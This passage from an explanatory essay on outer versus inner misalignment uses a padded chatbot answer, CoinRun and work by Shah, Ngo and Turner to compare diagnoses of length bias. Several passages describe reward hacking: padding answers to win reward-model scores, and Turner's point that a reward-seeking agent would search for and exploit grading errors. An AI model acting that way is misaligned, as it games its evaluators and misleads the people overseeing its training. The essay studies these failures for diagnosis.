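The root-cause scheme classifies a failure by whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were mainly responsible. This suits mixed cases, but many have no single root cause. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a 2023 blog post, uses CoinRun to illustrate the difficulty. It suggests that a reward for reaching the coin quickly might have helped the agent generalize, or that the algorithm may have settled on one strategy before exploring enough. The post favors saying that several of these problems occurred together. The padded answer could likewise have come from a slight imbalance in the labels, a reward model that exaggerated it, a weak KL penalty and a starting model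 that was already wordy. Fixing any one of these might have made the answer shorter.

The root cause of a bias can be hard to find even with access to a model's internals. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies a related habit, in which language models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue, meaning text that points to another option without giving real evidence for it. In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads (components that pass information between words) to their values without the cue reversed most of the changed answers. According to the paper, later training tunes a mechanism built during pretraining. Training a model as an assistant could strengthen cue-following in the chat format even when no training data targeted it, and in 12 of 13 comparisons the effect grew further between DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning. Pretraining, assistant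 training and reinforcement learning all seem to have contributed. These cues were in the prompts, so length bias may have developed differently.

Shah concludes that "outer" and "inner" are more useful for planning than for diagnosis. Developers should decide what counts as good feedback, arrange to provide it, and then work on making the model generalize well from it. The developers of the Eiffel Tower chatbot could do this without classifying its padded answer as an outer or inner failure. They would decide whether unrequested background is ever welcome, check that the labels and the reward model reflect that decision, and test the policy on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

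### How much the reward would have to change

Ngo keeps the two categories but defines them in several ways. The simplest is the footnote's test, by which the padded answer is a misspecification because it scores higher than the short one. *Outer vs inner misalignment* also proposes measuring cause by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the bad behaviour. The failure is outer if correcting a few examples would have a large effect, and inner if strong inductive biases would produce the behaviour under almost any reward.

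Padding and CoinRun differ more clearly on this measure than on most others. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the labels on the Stack data, the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's. Changing the reward was enough, so this padding counts as an outer failure. The CoinRun agent's rewards were already correct, so the fix was to change the levels. If a policy kept padding after every reasonable correction to its reward, it would be more like the CoinRun agent.

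Ngo also considers systems that continue to learn after release. If new feedback quickly changes such a system's goal, the failure is outer, because its developers could have prevented it by choosing better rewards. If the goal persists despite a great deal of new feedback, the failure may be inner. A habit can fall between the two by this measure. For example, further training removed most of the preference for option A on some tasks but left it on others.

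Alex Turner rejects the division more thoroughly in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, arguing that a training loss or reward shapes a network as a chisel shapes a statue, and doesn't have to resemble the result. Rewarding an agent for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. The reward need not express everything the designers want, and the agent need not end up caring about the reward. Turner thinks it would be a mistake to aim for an agent that does care about it, because such an agent would search for errors in the grading. A chatbot that perfectly pursued a flawed reward model's score would pad its answers whenever that raised the score, and would exploit every other flaw it could find.

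Turner asks which computations training strengthened, rather than whether the behaviour matches the reward. GRPO's division by answer length makes answers longer, and Turner's approach describes this better than either of the usual categories, since neither the reward nor a confounded cue causes it. However, the chisel metaphor doesn't predict which computations an update will strengthen. In this case, the prediction came from the algorithm's arithmetic.

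### What each explanation predicts

Even if the categories are unclear, the four places where a bias can enter lead to different predictions. The table assumes that only one of them is at fault and considers four changes:

- Balanced labels: developers balance the labels for length, then retrain the reward model and the policy.
- Corrected reward: they keep the labels but remove the reward model's bonus for padding, then retrain the policy from its original starting point.
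- Changed task: they give the finished policy a kind of prompt that is rare in training and for which a short answer is more useful.
- Request for brevity: they ask the finished policy for a short answer.

The changed task is the most informative test if developers also show the padded and short versions of an answer to raters and to the reward model. If both raters and the reward model prefer the padded version, the bias probably started with the raters. If only the reward model prefers it, as in the Eiffel Tower example, the reward model is the likely source. If both prefer the short version and the policy still pads, the cause must be the optimizer or the policy's generalization, and retraining with a different update rule could help distinguish between them. A request for brevity is the least informative test, because most explanations predict at least somewhat shorter answers.

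| Source of the bias | Balanced labels | Corrected reward | Changed task | Request for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Padding mostly disappears | Padding disappears, but raters like the new answers less | Padding continues where raters would favour it | Answers become short if raters penalize ignored requests |
| Reward model | Padding shrinks if an imbalance in the labels taught the bias, but may persist if length still tracks quality | Padding disappears, and raters like the new answers at least as much | Padding continues where the reward model overvalues length, even if raters prefer short answers | Answers shorten if the reward model values following the request more than length |
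| Optimizer (faulty update rule) | Little change | Little change | Padding may continue even where the reward model prefers short answers | No clear prediction |
| Policy's generalization | Little change if long answers still earn the most reward in training | Little change, because the training scores were already correct | Padding continues even where the reward model prefers short answers | Answers may shorten only partly if such requests were rare in training |
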